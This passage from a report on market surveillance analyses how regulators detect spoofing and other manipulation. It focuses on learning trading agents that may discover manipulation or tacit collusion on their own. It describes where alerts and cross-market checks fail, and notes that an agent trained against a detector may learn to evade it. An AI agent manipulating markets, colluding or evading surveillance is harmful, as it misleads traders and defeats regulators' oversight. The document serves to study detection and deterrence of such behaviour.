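Urra's trading in Italian bond futures on 28 June 2016 would have triggered it. In the matching episode that Leonard and colleagues found, the order to sell 90 contracts reached the exchange just before 7:47:52, and 30 contracts traded immediately. The bid for 444 contracts arrived 7.6 seconds later. It was almost five times as large as the sell order and lasted four or five seconds.

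An analyst who received this alert would have to look for an innocent explanation, such as a client's order that needed hedging or another strategy running at the same time. One episode is rarely enough to rule these out, so the analyst would search for repetitions. If the trading still looked suspicious, the firm or the exchange would report it to the regulator, which would then collect the trader's other orders, messages and testimony.

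The FCA's case relied on details that a single alert can't provide. Urra's large orders were often for the same number of contracts, whereas orders that hedge clients' trades should vary with what the clients want. He also tended to show his large orders in full, and more often used iceberg orders, which display only part of their size, for small ones. A trader worried about revealing too much would normally hide the large orders.

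The FCA described ten of its 129 occasions as a sample, and Leonard and colleagues asked how it had chosen them. If it had picked the ten most incriminating, they would show little about the rest. All 129 have the same problem, because an investigator who counts the episodes that fit a pattern should also count the large orders that don't. The Upper Tribunal still ruled for the FCA, about nine years after the trades.

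An investigation of a learned policy could begin the same way. The policy's orders might be even easier to recognize, because training without enforcement wouldn't reward it for varying its order sizes as Sarao did. The cases would differ once investigators asked why the large orders were placed. If the firm's staff truthfully answered that they didn't know, the regulator might drop the case, infer intent from the pattern, or charge the firm with poor supervision. It could do any of these without publicly finding that the agent had learned the behaviour.

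### Why most alerts lead nowhere

Manipulation is rare compared with honest trading, so even an accurate alert will produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million trading sequences are spoofing, an alert that catches 90% of the spoofing and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else will flag 90 spoofing sequences and about 1,000 others.

| | Sequences | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 100 | 90 |
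| Honest | 999,900 | About 1,000 |

Only about 8% of the alerts are correct. At ten minutes each, an analyst would need more than 180 hours to review them all.

Repeated alerts are better evidence of spoofing than a single alert, but they have to be judged against how much someone trades. If one in 1,000 honest order sequences triggers a false alert, an honest market maker that completes 20,000 a day would trigger about 20 false alerts daily, more than a small trader who spoofed five times. Surveillance staff need to compare the number of alerts with the number of sequences that could have caused one, and with the rate for similar traders.

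A more serious limitation of alerts based on past cases is that they can miss emergent violations. Firms and regulators know what spoofing looks like because people have been doing it for years. A learning agent might find a manipulation that nobody has described, perhaps with small orders spread over several minutes, and no existing alert would match it. Software that searches for anything unusual could flag the orders, but it could also flag new strategies that are lawful.

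### Activity spread across markets and firms

Someone who manipulates one market to profit in another leaves half of the evidence in each. Suppose a program buys shares to raise an index and holds a contract that pays out on that index. The stock exchange sees only eager buying, and the other market sees only an ordinary bet on a rising price. If the contract is an option on a US exchange, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) contains both halves, but if it is a future, different exchanges hold the two halves, under different regulators.

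Even with a common database, someone has to think to compare the right accounts. Better Markets (2026), a campaign group that defends the CAT, cites a $47 million front-running case that the SEC brought in 2022 against a financial professional, Billimek, and an associate. Front-running is trading ahead of someone else's large order. The trades were suspicious because they came before orders by Billimek's employer.

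The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the size of the groups being tested. Suppose a test for suspicious behaviour wrongly flags one in 10,000 innocent cases. Among 1,000 innocent traders tested separately, it would usually flag nobody. But those traders form 499,500 pairs, which would produce about 50 false alerts, and more than 166 million groups of three, which would produce about 16,600. A regulator can reduce these numbers by checking only traders who are active in the same securities. It can also demand stronger evidence, but then it will miss more real manipulation.

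Access to the data is another obstacle. Nasdaq and Cboe, two large exchange companies, have asked for equal access to CAT data among the exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies, according to Legis1. Banks and trading firms face a similar problem internally when they use separate surveillance systems for shares, futures and bonds. *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* (Haque, June 2026) covered calls for trading desks to connect these systems and suggested that AI could help.

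Tacit collusion between learning agents would be even harder to find. Each agent in Dou and colleagues' market traded less than it would have under competition, but no order misled anyone, so there is no deceptive sequence to search for. A regulator would need either a good estimate of how much the agents would have traded under competition or a market shock large enough to make the agents punish each other.

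### AI on the regulators' side

Several agencies have turned to AI for help. In October 2026, Selig said the CFTC was building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. He had told Congress earlier that year that the agency was already using AI and automation in surveillance. In Britain, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi said AI agents could help staff review cases and notice gaps in intelligence, while specialists would keep making the difficult judgments, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies also use AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

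Such tools could help most with the slow work that follows an alert. If software gathered the news, the trader's other orders and earlier alerts before an analyst opened the file, the 180 hours in the example might fall to 30. The regulator could then use a more sensitive alert, even though it would produce more false alarms. Monitoring communications is less promising for emergent violations, because staff who don't know what their agent is doing won't write about it.

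AI could also make it practical to search for unfamiliar patterns across markets. But a model trained on past enforcement cases would mainly learn to recognize violations that people designed, since those are the ones regulators have labelled.

### Does surveillance deter an optimizer?

A person who cares only about money compares the gain from a violation with the expected fine, $pF$, where $p$ is the chance of punishment and $F$ is the penalty. The expected fine can deter a learning agent only if it enters the agent's objective. An agent trained in a simulator without enforcement is never fined during training, so doubling $F$ or tripling the number of investigators would not change the policy it learns.

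The designers could add fines to the simulator, but rare events are hard to learn from. If an agent that spoofs has a one in 10,000 chance of a fine on each simulated day, it has a 95% chance of completing 500 days without one. Charging the expected fine $pF$ for every violation would solve this problem, but the simulator would need a detector to recognize violations, and an agent trained against a detector may learn to evade it.

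Agents don't learn the lesson from live trading either, because sanctions arrive too late. Learning algorithms usually give less weight to later rewards. Suppose the weight falls by 0.01% each second and a trading day lasts 8.5 hours. A fine that arrives one trading day after the violation has about 5% of its full weight. After five trading days, a €1 million fine affects the agent's estimate as much as an immediate loss of about 23 cents. Real cases take years, and by then a firm would probably have replaced the agent many times.

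Agents built on language models are a partial exception, because the threat of punishment can influence them even if they have never been punished. The warning about trading licences in Agrawal and colleagues' auction may have lowered prices in this way.

For most learning agents, deterrence has to work through the people who choose the objective and decide what to test. They face a different calculation, because they may not know whether there is anything to deter. Let $u$ be the probability, in the firm's view, that its agent has learned to manipulate the market. Before any test, the expected penalty is

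$$u\,p\,F.$$

If the firm puts $u$ at 2% and faces a 10% chance of getting caught and a €5 million fine, its expected penalty is €10,000, so a thorough test that costs €40,000 isn't worth the money. If better surveillance raises the chance of getting caught to 50%, the expected penalty becomes €50,000 and the firm should run the test. Surveillance can therefore reduce emergent violations even though the agent has no information about it. The effect is weaker if the firm underestimates $u$, which is more likely when the public record contains no emergent violations.

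### How much manipulation goes undetected?

*Stock Price Manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2014) estimates that traders manipulate about 1% of closing prices, the offence the SEC accused Athena of, and that the authorities detect and prosecute only a small fraction of this manipulation. The estimate is based on hand-collected prosecution cases and a statistical method that allows for incomplete detection. In a market with 4,000 listed stocks, 1% would mean 40 manipulated prices a day, or about 10,000 a year.

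The estimate needs strong assumptions because prosecution data give only the product $md$, where $m$ is the share of closing prices that traders manipulate and $d$ is the share of manipulations that lead to prosecution. Suppose prosecutors bring cases over one closing price in 100,000. Traders could be manipulating 1% of prices while prosecutors pursue one manipulation in 1,000, or manipulating 0.1% while prosecutors pursue one in 100. To tell these apart, researchers need factors that affect manipulation and detection differently, and a wrong assumption about those factors would change the estimate.

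The 1% figure is therefore a rough guide, and it covers only closing prices, so it should not be used as a rate for spoofing or for learning agents. The conclusion that most manipulation goes unpunished is safer than the exact number. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš also found that regulators' budgets strongly affect both manipulation and its detection, so the recent fall in the CFTC's cases should be interpreted with caution.

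### How many programs could have learned a violation?

The record might also lack emergent violations because few trading programs can produce them. In the AFM's 2023 survey, Dutch firms that trade with their own money used machine learning in 80% to 100% of their trading algorithms, but a program counts as using machine learning even if a model only forecasts the price and fixed rules place the orders. The forecasting model can't learn to place false bids, though people could still tune the whole program until it spoofed.

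Newer figures suggest that full autonomy is much rarer than machine learning. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which covered banks and insurers as well as traders, 75% of UK financial firms used AI, but only 2% of the reported uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The AI agents used by Robinhood's retail customers are the main exception, and they have hardly existed long enough for an investigation to finish.

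The enforcement record mostly covers a period when few programs could learn to spoof from start to finish. It is more informative about tuned programs, which have been common for decades, but tuning leaves little public evidence unless investigators ask for the test results.

### What an empty record would look like

None of the sixteen cases compared earlier is a confirmed emergent violation. How surprising this is depends on how likely regulators are to detect such a violation and record it as emergent.

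Imagine 1,000 violations, of which 500 are designed and 500 emergent. Regulators sanction 10% of the designed ones and identify them as designed. They sanction only 0.5% of the emergent ones and identify them as emergent. The record then contains 50 designed violations and 2.5 emergent ones on average, so the emergent share is

$$\frac{2.5}{50+2.5}\approx 4.8\%.$$

Emergent violations make up half of all violations but only about a twentieth of the record. If someone draws 20 cases at random from a large record like this, the chance that none is emergent is $(1-0.048)^{20}$, or about 38%.

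The rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The table varies only the rate for emergent violations.

| Emergent violations sanctioned and identified | Emergent share of the record | Chance of none in 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | About one in a million |
| 2% | 17% | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 82% |

If regulators identified emergent violations as well as other violations, finding no emergent violations among 20 cases would be very strong evidence that they are rare. If regulators identified only 0.5% of emergent violations, the same finding would be weak evidence. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that half of violations are emergent or that none are should lower the probability of the first from 50% to about 27%.

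If regulators sanctioned 5% of emergent violations, half the rate for designed ones, and recognized only a tenth of those as emergent, the record would correctly identify just 0.5% of emergent violations, even with adequate surveillance. The other sanctioned cases would be recorded as deliberate spoofing or weak controls. US spoofing law requires intent, which keeps other emergent violations off the record altogether. Settlements remove more information, because a firm that pays without admitting anything seldom has to explain how it trained or tuned a program.

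The record also omits violations that firms catch and fix themselves. If an engineer finds during testing that an agent places large bids that never get filled, the firm can change the objective and retrain the agent. No customer is harmed and no exchange raises an alert, so nobody outside the firm finds out. These discoveries would be some of the best evidence about optimizers, but firms have good commercial reasons to keep them private.

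Regulators could avoid much of this problem by inspecting learning agents at random instead of waiting for alerts. Inspectors would test whether an order benefits the agent only when it is visible and unfilled. If 5% of agents manipulated the market and the test reliably detected it, inspecting 60 agents at random would find at least one manipulator about 95% of the time.
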